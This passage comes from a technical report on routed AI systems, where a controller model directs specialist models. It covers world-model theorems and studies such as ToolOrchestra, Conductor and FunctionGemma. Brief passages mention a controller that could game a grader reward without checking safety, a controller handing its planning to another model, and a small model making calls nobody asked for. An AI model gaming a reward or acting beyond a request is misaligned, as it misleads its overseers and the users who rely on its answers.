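An agent that is competent at longer goals must have more accurate information. Even the agent in the third row, which achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, makes choices that narrow down the probability. For any failure rate below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer.

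In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat an event that happens one time in 100 as if it never happens. Richens and colleagues point out that imperfect agents don't have to learn rare transitions. This matters for medicines, where a serious side effect can be rarer than one in 100.

#### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof uses goals that make the agent bet. Suppose the agent must run the text reader on ten photographs and can succeed in either of two ways. It can press button A first and then get at most *k* readable results, or press button B first and then get more than *k*. The agent has no influence over how many photographs turn out to be readable, so the best it can do is press the button for the likelier result. With a reader that succeeds 30% of the time, the chances are:

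| *k* | At most *k* readable (A) | More than *k* readable (B) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | B |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | A |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | A |

A perfect agent switches from B to A at *k* = 3. An observer who knows nothing about the reader can divide 3 by the ten tries and estimate its success rate at 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could range from 0.2 to 0.4. Each try counts as two subgoals (running the reader and getting the specified result) and the button is one more, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. The depths of 11 and 101 in the earlier table correspond to 5 and 50 tries.

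For this to work, the agent only has to be competent at a short series of bets for each transition, not at every possible goal. Users don't make requests in the form of these bets, such as asking for at most three readable photographs out of ten. Richens and colleagues think other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, but they leave identifying them to future work, so it is still a conjecture that the result extends to ordinary requests.

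The agent also has to press a button before it has run the reader. If it could test the reader on a few photographs first, it could begin with no information and count the successes. HuggingGPT's controller similarly writes its whole plan before any specialist has run. A controller that can look something up and revise its plan based on the result might need less knowledge at the start.

#### An experiment with 20 states

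Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, using a simplified version of the bets. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The estimates were good even though the agents violated the theorem's assumption about the failure rate by failing completely on some goals.

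However, these agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned from the random steps. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover an existing model, but it isn't evidence that an agent built without one would acquire one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) comes closer to that case, giving conditions for recovering an environment from an agent that learned only how much future reward to expect from each action. The method doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly observe.

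### Goals that end after one step

Theorem 2 is about agents that care only about the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices put no limit on any single transition probability. Suppose the agent must get readable text on its next step and can use either of two readers. It should choose the better reader whether the two succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10% of the time, so an observer can't tell from its choice which pair of success rates is correct.

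Choosing a model once is a task of this kind. A selector such as TRINITY's 10,240-weight head only has to give the best model the highest score, and the scores need not match the models' real chances of success. Theorem 2 is therefore consistent with the finding that very small components can do selection well. Selection can still be hard, because the selector has to rank the models correctly, which the methods on the routing plateau failed to do for hard requests.

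Selection is not a one-step task when a choice depends on what will happen later. For example, TRINITY might call a Thinker for a plan that will help the next Worker, even though the Thinker produces no answer itself. The distinction in the theorems is therefore between choosing once and choosing as part of a sequence, which isn't quite the same as the distinction between selection and decomposition.

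One-step goals also explain a weakness in an older argument. People often cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in that theorem could be a policy of taking the same action in every state. By that standard, a controller that sent every request to the same translator could count as a model of the world. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) likewise argues that a constant policy can be good enough for goals with a depth of 1.

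### From the theorem to a controller

#### Short plans

The theorem requires very little of an agent that makes only short plans. The correct Sintrom plan had four steps. Counting each call and its result as separate subgoals gives a depth of 8, and for *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.2 the possible error at that depth is 0.30. For comparison, always guessing 0.5 without looking at the agent gives an error of at most 0.5. So a controller could be competent at all goals of this length and still have only a rough idea of how its specialists behave. The theorem requires much more of assistants that work through dozens or hundreds of dependent steps.

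#### Closed domains

The theorem requires a world model only of the environment in which the agent is competent, so a controller for a closed domain needs only a narrow one. A controller that plans photograph repairs has to predict what happens when one specialist removes noise and another sharpens the result, but nothing about medicines or customs. This fits the OpenAGI results, in which small trained controllers did well on image tasks and badly on others.

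In a large environment, an agent's competence will probably be uneven. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that a common kind of imperfect agent, which follows fixed rules and looks only at the current state and the goal, cannot keep to any fixed failure rate as goals get deeper without limit. Because success often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website or choosing the right version of a product, they instead measure competence on goals that depend on a single transition. They show that an agent that is good at those goals must have an accurate estimate for that transition.

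In the Sintrom request, the critical step is converting the brand name to an ingredient. A developer could focus on making a narrow controller reliable at steps like this one. But the procedure in *World Models in Pieces* takes the true transition probability as an input. It can therefore only check an agent's knowledge of steps that somebody already understands, so it is little help with requests that nobody foresaw.

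#### New goals and new environments

Theorem 1 is about new goals in an environment that stays the same. Zhu treats the task and the environment as things that can vary separately. A household robot could get a new task in a familiar kitchen, or a familiar task in a new one.

Suppose a user asks whether they may take Sintrom through customs in Japan. The question is only a new goal if the controller's environment already includes a search tool for official rules and the controller can predict roughly what a search will return. If nothing in its environment relates to borders, the question belongs to a new environment and Theorem 1 doesn't apply.

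Richens and colleagues argue that handling new environments takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in one environment. An agent can be perfect at every goal in one environment without knowing which of two related features causes the other. For example, a controller might choose a table of brand names by the language on the box. That works as long as every Spanish-language box comes from Spain. It could fail for a box from Mexico, because the country determines both the language and the brand names, and the controller never had to learn that. Open-ended requests often involve changes like this, so the theorem probably understates what a system must know to handle them.

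#### Knowledge outside the controller

The theorem treats the agent as a black box that receives a goal and a history and returns an action. A routed system as a whole fits that description, and the proof does not identify which part of the system holds the world model. When TRINITY calls GPT-5 as a Thinker, most of the knowledge behind the plan is in GPT-5. For the medicine request, that knowledge could be in a database of brand names, and a symbolic planner gets its world model from a written description of what each action does. Richens and colleagues write that an agent must have "learned" its model, but their proof shows only that the agent's choices determine a model, which a programmer could have supplied.

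The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is more accurate than "need". As the researchers say, the theorem proves that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

One could instead count the controller alone as the agent and the pool of specialists as its environment. The controller must then contain a model of the specialists. It has to predict that the interaction checker will return nothing for a brand name, but it doesn't have to know that Sintrom is a brand of acenocoumarol. A developer could measure many of the probabilities in this model by running each specialist on sample inputs, as for a nearest-neighbour selector.

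This reading favours narrow controllers, but it depends on describing the states coarsely, as "we have a brand name" or "we have an ingredient". Some component must work out from the word "Sintrom" which of these states the system is in. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the state directly, so it does not cover this step. For requests in ordinary language, recognising the state may require much of the general knowledge at issue in the argument.

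#### Assumptions about the environment

Theorem 1 also assumes that the environment is finite, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. In an open pool, the probabilities change whenever a developer updates a specialist. Once a user has taken the ibuprofen, no action leads back to the earlier state. The controller also can't see everything relevant, such as whether the user takes another medicine they haven't mentioned.

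Harder conditions don't remove a controller's need for knowledge. Richens and colleagues expect realistic environments to be more demanding, but their proof doesn't establish that.

### Randomness and hidden states

Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (February 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only partly. Both changes bring the theorem closer to real controllers, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness and users don't tell them everything.

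For a random agent, the observer looks at which button the agent presses more often. With *N* tries, which is a depth of 2*N* + 1, the error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*)*L* / *N* ) + 2*L*/(3*N*) + 1/*N*

where *L* is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ). For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, this gives 0.13 at a depth of 101, compared with 0.08 in the original theorem. At a depth of 11 it gives 0.64, which is no information at all. The result also requires a failure rate below 0.5. An agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate without any knowledge of the reader.

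Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough to reveal a world model in the choices of agents that don't act at random. Each goal needs only two alternatives, such as two readable results or five unreadable ones in a row, while the original bets combined a huge number of possible sequences. Such an agent therefore doesn't have to be as general as Richens and colleagues assumed.

The bound for random agents still holds when states are hidden, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so after pressing a button the agent can move at random and will eventually complete all its tries. It needs knowledge only to choose which button to press. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, a perfect agent might not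 need to know the true probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

A user who asks about taking Sintrom with ibuprofen wants to avoid bleeding, which is a goal about the true state of the world. Controller training usually rewards something observable, such as whether a grader accepts the reply. If graders accept "no known interaction" without checking how the system arrived at it, a controller could get perfect marks without distinguishing a safe combination from a failed search. Cifuentes's theorem doesn't cover a controller trained that way.

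Nayebi analyzes hidden states through what the agent observes. Different hidden worlds can produce identical observations, so competence doesn't generally reveal the hidden probabilities. But a competent agent's memory must distinguish between two histories if they lead to clearly different results on the tests. For example, a controller whose memory recorded only "empty result" couldn't tell whether it had searched for "Sintrom", and should search again using the ingredient, or had already searched for "acenocoumarol". *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a related setting in which nobody tells the agent its task, so any information about the world has to be in its memory.

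Nayebi also assumes that an agent does well on average rather than on every test. This is more realistic for a controller, but it gives a weaker guarantee. His error bound for fully observed environments is always larger than the average failure rate, however long the goals are. With an average failure rate of 0.2, the bound therefore stays above 0.2, whereas Theorem 1 gave 0.08 for a failure rate of 0.2 on every goal. Much of the original theorem's strength comes from ruling out agents that do well on most tests but very badly on a few.

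### What open-ended requests require

An assistant that could reliably carry out long plans for almost any request, and get them right the first time, would have to contain broad information about how the world responds to actions. A developer can put that information in the controller, the specialists, a database or fixed code, but cannot leave it out. This conclusion is weaker than premise 2. It allows a narrow controller with a pool that contains broad information, and it implies nothing about the controller's parameter count or other possible uses.

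Under the narrow-only tier, no single open component could hold all of this information in a form that made the component a general model. Different components in the pool would have to hold different pieces of it, and the controller would have to find the right piece for a request nobody had planned for. No theorem yet shows whether that search requires a general model.

The theorem also doesn't require encyclopaedic knowledge. The world model it requires consists of probabilities about what follows an action, so a fact belongs in the model only if it changes those probabilities. The model would include the fact that the interaction checker lists drugs by ingredient, but not the year Sintrom went on sale, unless somebody's goal depends on it. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must track a difference its goals never test. Open-ended requests could eventually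 test almost any fact, but an imperfect agent can still ignore the ones that rarely matter.

Storing facts would not be enough either. A controller could store the fact that Sintrom is a brand name for acenocoumarol and still send the brand name to the checker, because it couldn't predict that the search would return nothing. A controller that looks up unfamiliar names doesn't need to store that fact, but it would have to predict which searches are worthwhile in subjects it had never seen. The proofs give no estimate of how much general training this would take.

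## Comparing whole systems with different controllers

Most of the experiments above tested one of the controller's jobs at a time. A swap test can instead compare whole systems by changing the controller, keeping the same pool of models, and scoring the finished answers. Running one controller with several pools then shows how much the score depends on the models it calls.

The main confound in swap tests is that a stronger controller may score higher because it solves the task itself. Suppose the pool for medicine boxes stays the same, and GPT-5 gives the right warning more often as the controller than a small model does. The score would be the same whether GPT-5 wrote better plans or ignored the specialists and wrote the warning from memory, having learned in training that Sintrom is a blood thinner.

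Experimenters can check for this by running each controller without the pool or by counting its calls to the pool. They could also write requests that no controller can answer from memory. For example, they could invent a brand name, Tarmolex, and enter it in the pool's database as a brand of acenocoumarol. A controller would then have to use the database to answer questions about Tarmolex correctly.

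A model in the pool can also do work meant for the controller, such as planning. A controller that forwards every request unchanged to GPT-5 will score about as well as GPT-5, but that score is not evidence that the controller can plan.

### Reasoning in the controller, size in the pool

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran swaps in both directions. The controller could call three sub-agents, one to search the web, one to write and run code, and one to read files. The controller and sub-agents were all general language models from the Qwen3 family, so each sub-agent was specialized only by its tool. At every turn, the controller read a short record of the analysis and results so far, which was kept in a shared memory.

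The researchers varied the size of the controller, the size of the sub-agents, and whether each model wrote out its reasoning before acting. The table shows accuracy on GAIA, a set of 165 questions for AI assistants. Many of the questions require web searches or attached files.

| Controller | 1.7B sub-agents | 8B sub-agents | 32B sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no reasoning | 7.9 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
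| 8B, only the controller reasons | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| 32B, all models reason | 22.4 | 21.2 | 23.6 |

When the 8B controller reasoned, the size of the sub-agents made almost no difference, since the scores of 23.0 and 23.6 are only one question apart. Without reasoning, the scores were much lower and their size mattered more. Żywot and colleagues conclude that systems like this are "planner-limited rather than executor-limited", meaning that improving the controller helps more than improving the models it calls.

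The results support this for reasoning but not for size. The paper describes the gains from a 32B controller as moderate, but with 8B sub-agents and reasoning in every model, the 32B controller scored 21.2 and the 8B controller 24.8.

#### How much the controller did alone

The same study contains most of the data needed to check for the confound. All results in the table below use the 8B model with reasoning. AIME here means 60 competition mathematics problems, and MuSiQue is a set of questions that require several facts from different documents.

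| Set-up | GAIA | AIME | GPQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone, no tools | 8.5 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| Controller uses the tools itself | 21.8 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 13.0 |
| Full system with sub-agents | 23.0 | 55.0 | 58.6 | 14.0 |
| Full system without the web searcher | 13.3 | 58.3 | 57.1 | 4.0 |
| Full system without the shared memory | 21.8 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 18.0 |

On AIME, the model scored 36.7 alone and 55.0 in the system. Alone, it could solve most of the problems the system solved, so the system's score is a poor measure of coordination. The gain of 18.3 points, or 11 problems, probably came from having the model write an analysis, store it and reread it before answering, which one model can do without a pool. When the controller reasoned, it made no tool calls on AIME, and removing the shared memory brought the score back to 36.7.

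The pattern is nearly the same on GPQA. The controller made only five tool calls on 198 questions, and without the memory its score fell almost to the score it got alone.

GAIA and MuSiQue are better tests, because the controller did badly on both without tools. Removing the web searcher lowered the score by almost 10 points on GAIA and by 10 on MuSiQue. Yet the controller did nearly as well on GAIA when it used the tools directly, scoring 21.8 compared with 23.0 for the full system, a difference of two questions. Most of the benefit came from the search engine and the files, and the language models in between added little. This would explain why the size of those models hardly mattered. That finding is weak evidence that the quality of a translator or a text reader wouldn't matter, because a controller calls those specialists only for their ability.

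Reasoning did improve coordination in some cases. One GAIA question was about what a television character says in an online video. Without reasoning, the controller called a nonexistent video-analysis tool 15 times and then ran out of turns. With reasoning, it ran one web search and found the line. The controller only had to detect that the tool was missing and find the answer another way, which required no knowledge of the programme.

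Żywot and colleagues list their use of a single model family, Qwen3, as a limitation. Reasoning mode might help more or less in another family. Models with similar training may also make similar mistakes, so that a larger sub-agent corrects fewer of the controller's errors. The lack of controllers smaller than 8 billion parameters is a more serious gap. If the controller limits the system's performance, a 1.7B controller with 32B sub-agents should do much worse than a 32B controller with 1.7B sub-agents, but the study included only the second combination.

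### ToolOrchestra: one pool, seven controllers

In the GAIA experiment, no model in the pool was larger than 32B. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) gave a small controller access to much stronger models. Researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong trained the controller from Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. In each of up to 50 turns, the controller reasons, calls a tool or a model, and reads the result. The pool in the main test contained search tools, a code interpreter, specialist models for mathematics and programming, and general models including GPT-5.

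#### The reward and the training data

An attempt scores zero if GPT-5 judges its answer wrong. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of accuracy, cost, speed and the use of particular tools, with weights that represent how much a user cares about each. Before adding these quantities, the training software scales each one across a batch of attempts at the same request, so that the best attempt gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

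Suppose a user gives accuracy a weight of 1 and cost a weight of 0.5, and the controller makes three attempts:

| Attempt | Answer | Cost | Scaled cost score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 2 cents | 0.89 | 1.44 |
| B | Correct | 10 cents | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | Wrong | 1 cent | 1 | 0 |

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if the attempt's reward is above the batch average, here 0.81, and less likely if it is below. It adjusts the choices in attempt A the most. Attempt C cost the least but gets no reward, so the controller can't increase its reward by saving money on wrong answers.

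The training data combined an existing set of reasoning problems with about 4,000 synthetic tasks in ten domains, including travel, finance and medicine. For each domain, a language model generated a database and a set of functions, then wrote tasks together with the correct function calls. The researchers removed tasks that language models could not solve in eight attempts. They also removed tasks that needed no function call, which kept the controller from earning rewards on the synthetic tasks by answering from memory. Each training example offered a random subset of the tools, at varying prices, so that the controller couldn't just memorise which model was best.

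#### Results with the same pool

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions in many subjects. The table lists HLE scores for seven controllers with the same pool. The number of calls is an average over HLE and two other benchmarks, and the cost is an average over HLE and one other.

| Controller | HLE | Calls to GPT-5 per request | Cost per request (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.7 | 1.8 | 19.7 |
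| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 25.8 | 5.1 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 30.6 | 6.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8 | 6.2 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 34.6 | 6.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 37.1 | 1.6 | 9.2 |

("Untrained" means without the training as a controller.)

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the pool but one of the worst controllers. It scored 23.4 on HLE with no tools and 35.1 with only search and a code interpreter. As a controller, it called the weaker GPT-5-mini about twice as often as it called another copy of itself. So its general ability didn't make it good at choosing which model to call. The confound can't have helped it much, since it would have scored higher by answering alone.

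The six untrained controllers rank in almost the same order by HLE score as by calls to GPT-5, with one tie. This swap test therefore measured, in large part, how often each controller passed work to the best model in the pool. The untrained Qwen3-8B beat several larger models, apparently mainly by calling GPT-5 often.

The trained controller is an exception to this pattern, scoring highest with the fewest calls to GPT-5 and at a third of the untrained version's cost. Both versions have the same size and original training, so the 6.5-point gap between them is the study's clearest evidence that training a model as a controller helps. The trained controller's lead over GPT-5 with search and code is only 2 points.

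It's very unlikely that the trained controller was answering the questions itself. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 3.2 on HLE without tools and 4.7 with search and code. Su and colleagues didn't report a no-tools score for the trained version, but learning to call other models would hardly have enabled it to answer a third of the questions on an expert-level exam.

The knowledge came from the pool, since adding the specialist and general models to the basic tools raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's score by almost 26 points, from 4.7 to 30.6, while swapping controllers changed the score by at most 17. The pool did a different job in the GAIA experiment, where the result looks like the opposite. The sub-agents there mainly operated tools, whereas GPT-5 could answer a whole HLE question.

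#### A pool of unfamiliar models

Su and colleagues then replaced the models in the pool with ones the controller hadn't seen in training, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemma-3-27B. The controller had to choose among them using descriptions that a language model had written from each model's work on ten sample tasks.

The system scored 22.0 on HLE with the trained controller, 17.8 with Claude Opus 4.1 as the controller, 16.4 with GPT-5 and 12.6 with the untrained Qwen3-8B. Some of what the trained controller had learned about using models applied beyond its original pool.

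But its score had fallen from 37.1, and the new pool didn't include GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1, probably the strongest member, scored 19.8 alone with search and code. In both pools, the trained controller scored about 2 points higher than the best general model did with those tools. That gain did not come close to making up for the loss of GPT-5.

The trained controller also rarely called the specialists in the original pool. On average, it called the two mathematics models a combined 0.1 times per request and the specialist programming model 0.2 times. These models were cheap and the reward favoured low costs, so they were apparently seldom useful when GPT-5 and other general models were available.

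### Conductor: written plans from a 7B controller

ToolOrchestra's controller decides on one call at a time. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a controller that writes its whole plan first, as HuggingGPT's did. The plan has up to five steps, each with an instruction in ordinary English, the number of the model assigned to it, and a list of the earlier results that model can access.

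The researchers, mostly at Sakana AI, started from the 7B version of Qwen2.5 and trained it on only 960 problems in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. A plan earned 0 if software couldn't read it, 0.5 if it ran but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was correct. As in TRINITY, the pool contained GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four open general models.

The system averaged 77.3 over seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5 alone. Its largest gain over the best single model was on GPQA, where it scored 87.5 and Gemini scored 84.8. Three of the benchmarks, including GPQA, were absent from the training data. As in ToolOrchestra, a system with a small controller scored slightly higher than a strong general model in its pool.

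#### GPT-5 and Gemini as controllers

Nielsen and colleagues also tested larger models as the controller, using the same instructions and plan format. When GPT-5 could choose from all seven models, it used the weaker open ones badly. For example, it made them final checkers, and they spoiled the format of a correct answer. The researchers therefore also ran GPT-5 and Gemini with only the three closed models to choose from.

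| Controller | Pool | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025 | BigCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 7 models | 50.9 | 76.7 | 34.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 3 models | 67.4 | 93.3 | 33.1 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 3 models | 70.3 | 93.3 | 35.1 | 87.6 |
| Trained 7B | 7 models | 83.9 | 93.3 | 37.9 | 87.5 |
| None (GPT-5 alone) | none | 82.9 | 90.8 | 32.8 | 82.3 |

The trained controller has the highest average, but most of its lead over Gemini comes from LiveCodeBench, where it scored 13.6 points higher after training on earlier problems from that benchmark. On the other three benchmarks, which were not in its training data, it averaged 72.9 and Gemini averaged 72.0. The prompted general model was therefore about as good as the trained controller on new benchmarks. Training mainly taught the small controller which models to use for the kinds of task it had practised,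 which agrees with TRINITY's comparison of a trained selector with Gemini.

The bottom row also shows that a poor controller can be worse than having no controller. GPT-5 scored 15 points lower on LiveCodeBench when it controlled three models than when it worked alone.

#### What the written instructions added

To measure the value of decomposition, Nielsen and colleagues retrained the controller without it. This version still picked the models and decided which results each one received, but every model got the same instruction, "Solve the user question". The test limited the length of all outputs and kept reasoning to a minimum. The full controller averaged 72.4 on four benchmarks, the retrained version 70.5, and the best single model 64.1.

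Most of the average gain therefore remained without any subtasks. The exception was LiveCodeBench, where the score fell from 64.3 to 58.6, only about a point above GPT-5 alone. Its problems have long lists of constraints, and the controller often had one model work out a strategy before another wrote the code.

The study also compared controller sizes. A 3B version, trained in the same way, learned to call the same three models about as often as the 7B version did, but scored lower on LiveCodeBench, where the 7B version scored 64.3. The 3B version still beat every alternative the researchers tested, the best of which scored 58.4, so it trailed the 7B version by less than 6 points.

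Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to better instructions. In one example, a user asked for only the final answer to a mathematics problem. The 3B controller copied this requirement into its instruction to the first model, which left the next model with no working to check. A good controller has to recognise that such a rule applies only to the final reply. Model selection hardly changed between the 3B and 7B controllers, but the instructions improved. This fits the earlier evidence that choosing a model takes less ability than planning.

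Even the 7B controller sometimes left the planning to another model, which the researchers call abdication. For one programming problem, it told Gemini to break the task into subtasks and the other models to follow Gemini's plan. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training didn't favor planning by the controller when another model could do it better. High scores for the whole system therefore don't show how well a controller would plan for a pool of specialists that couldn't do the planning themselves.

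#### A pool of open models

Nielsen and colleagues also continued the training with random subsets of the pool, then tested the controller with open models only. It beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%, again with limits on output and reasoning. All the models in that system had open weights, so a user with enough hardware could run the whole system privately. But every model, including the one the controller was trained from, was general. So a routed system doesn't need a hosted controller, as long as developers are allowed to publish general models.

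### Newer systems

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes commercial versions, released in June, of both of the company's earlier designs. The faster one, Fugu, picks a model for each input as TRINITY does, but doesn't assign it a role. Fugu-Ultra writes plans of up to five steps, as Conductor does. Their pool of models included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

On 11 benchmarks, Fugu-Ultra beat the best of these three models on seven, tied on one and lost on three. Its wins ranged from 0.2 points on HLE to about 5 on two programming benchmarks. Most of the single models' scores came from their developers, who may have tested them differently, so the smallest margins are weak evidence of a real difference.

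Fugu was less consistent. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on problems in real software projects, it scored 59.0, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 on its own. Sending every request to Claude would apparently have been much better than choosing among models. Fugu-Ultra scored 73.7. Both controllers had access to Claude, so a strong pool of models doesn't guarantee a good result.

The models in the pool also did much of the error checking. In one case, Fugu-Ultra had GPT-5.5 set up a server for software packages, and GPT-5.5 ran a check that seemed to confirm it was running. Claude then reviewed the work and found that the check had reached a leftover process, not the server the user wanted. The controller asked for the review, but Claude, another general model, supplied the detailed software knowledge needed to recognise the leftover process.

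#### Gains with only one model

Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, tested a system whose pool contained only one language model. It served as both manager and worker, starting each call with a fresh context and sharing notes through files. The manager split up the problem and assigned one task at a time. For the 73 out of 100 problems that had public tests in a suitable format, ordinary software ran those tests on each new program.

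On 100 hard LiveCodeBench problems, this raised Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, from 66.8 to 92.4. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 80.8 to 88.0 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 88.4 to 92.0. Output roughly tripled on average. Gao and colleagues estimate that 5.6 of Qwen's 25.6 points came from avoiding a failure in which the model kept reasoning until it hit the length limit and left no program behind.

If a model can improve by more than 20 points by organising its own work and testing the results, a routed system may beat a single call to its best model without any benefit from mixing models. A fair comparison gives the single model a similar number of attempts and the same tests. Nielsen and colleagues did part of this by letting each model revise its answer five times. GPT-5 did best, averaging 64.5 on the four benchmarks, compared with Conductor's 72.4, so revision alone can't explain Conductor's lead.

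### Small controllers and narrow controllers

ToolOrchestra and Conductor show that a controller of 7 or 8 billion parameters can outperform GPT-5 in the same role. But a small model isn't necessarily a narrow one:

| | General | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Qwen3-8B, which attempts almost any request in text | The networks that plan answers to CLEVR's questions about simple shapes |
| Large | GPT-5 | The 72B AceMath verifier, which scores solutions to mathematics problems |

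The trained controllers are hard to place in this table because both started as general language models and had comparatively little further training. Conductor's 200 updates can't have taught it to read English, recognise a programming problem or see that a proof needs checking, so these abilities must have come from its original training. Neither study tested how much general ability the controllers kept, but with such light training they probably kept most of it.

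The results rule out one version of premise 2, that the controller must be among the strongest general models available. A much smaller model can control the system after training, and in Su and colleagues' test, even the untrained 8B model beat GPT-5. The five studies don't test the version that matters for the narrow-only tier, that the controller must have broad abilities of some kind, because every controller in them had such abilities.

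The pools limit the evidence just as much, because none of the five studies used a pool made up only of specialists. In every study, a controller could hand all or most of a request to a general language model, which could fill in missing steps and interpret vague instructions. Nielsen and colleagues describe adding models for other kinds of data, such as models that predict protein structures or control robots, as an unexplored extension.

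The missing experiment would compare two controllers, a general language model of about 8 billion parameters and a planner without general language training. Both would direct the same reader, translator, extractor and interaction checker, and both would get equal practice using them. Invented brand names would stop either controller from answering from memory. The experiment would test both on requests like those in the training data and on kinds of requests that the designers had left out. If the planner did worse than the language model only on the second set, it would still be good enough for an assistant with a fixed list of uses.

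## Running specialists without an open general controller

An assistant with a fixed list of uses doesn't need a controller that can plan for unfamiliar requests, because its designer can do the planning in advance. There are at least four other ways to run a pool of specialists without publishing a general controller. The five differ mainly in where the general knowledge comes from.

### Fixed workflows and closed action lists

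In a fixed workflow, the designer writes the steps as ordinary code. For the Sintrom box, the designer could put all four steps in one function that takes a photograph and the name of a second drug. The controller then only has to recognise that a request needs this function and fill in the two inputs. A closed action list is a set of such functions. Developers have trained very small language models to choose from these lists, a skill called function calling.

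#### TinyAgent

*TinyAgent* (2024) describes a Siri-like assistant that researchers at Berkeley built to run entirely on an Apple laptop. It had 16 functions for jobs such as sending email, creating calendar events and summarising documents. The controller wrote plans with dependencies and placeholders, much as HuggingGPT's did. To invite two people to a meeting, for example, it looked up both email addresses and passed them to the calendar function.

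GPT-4-Turbo generated the training data. Given sets of functions, it wrote realistic requests that needed them, along with the correct plans. This produced 80,000 training examples, and the whole dataset cost about $500. The table shows the percentage of plans with the right functions in the right order, on a test set of about 1,000 requests.

| Controller | Before training | After training | After training, with a function filter |
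|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 12.7 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| Wizard-2, 7B | 41.3 | 83.1 | 85.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.0 | not trained | not trained |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 79.1 | not trained | not trained |

The function filter is a separate small network that estimates from the request how likely each of the 16 functions is to be needed. Only functions above 50% go into the controller's prompt, about four on average. The researchers first tried picking the functions whose descriptions most resembled the request, but this missed about 5% of the functions needed. For example, a user who asks for a calendar invitation doesn't mention looking up an email address, so the request doesn't resemble the lookup function's description. The trained filter missed only 0.2%. Like ModularQA's decomposer, it had learned from examples to include steps that the user left out.

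The smaller model beat GPT-4-Turbo by only about ten requests in a thousand, and the comparison favours it. The test requests came from the same process as the training requests, so TinyAgent had been trained on very similar ones. The score also ignores most of the inputs to each function, so a plan that invited the wrong person to the meeting could still count as correct.

The TinyAgent paper argues that large models use much of their size to store facts that an assistant like this never needs. Its results support that for a list of 16 functions. But like the distilled decomposers, TinyAgent started from general language models and learned from a larger model's examples. The models and data are public, but anyone adding a medicine checker would need a source of new examples.

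#### FunctionGemma

Google released FunctionGemma in late 2025. It has 270 million parameters, about a quarter as many as the smaller TinyAgent. According to Google's *FunctionGemma model card*, a version for controlling a phone takes up 288 MB and starts responding in 0.3 seconds on a Samsung handset. Further training on phone actions, such as turning on the flashlight, raised its accuracy on them from 58% to 85%.

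Without further training, it does much worse on functions in general. The table gives its scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that *TinyLLM* (2025) also uses to compare small models for personal devices.

| Kind of request | Requests written for the benchmark | Requests contributed by users |
|---|---|---|
| One function available, one call needed | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Several functions available, one call needed | 63.5 | 25.7 |
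| One function available, several calls needed | 39.0 | 22.9 |
| Several functions available, several calls needed | 29.5 | 20.8 |

When none of the available functions fit the request, it correctly made no call 73.7% of the time. In the other 26.3% of cases, an assistant might have done something the user never asked for.

According to Google's *FunctionGemma formatting and best practices*, the company trained the model to make one call, or several independent calls at once, but not to use one result as the input to the next call. The guide's example of an unsupported request is to roll a 20-sided die and check whether the number is prime. The Sintrom plan is a chain of four such steps, so FunctionGemma would probably need either further training or a designer to put the whole chain inside one function.

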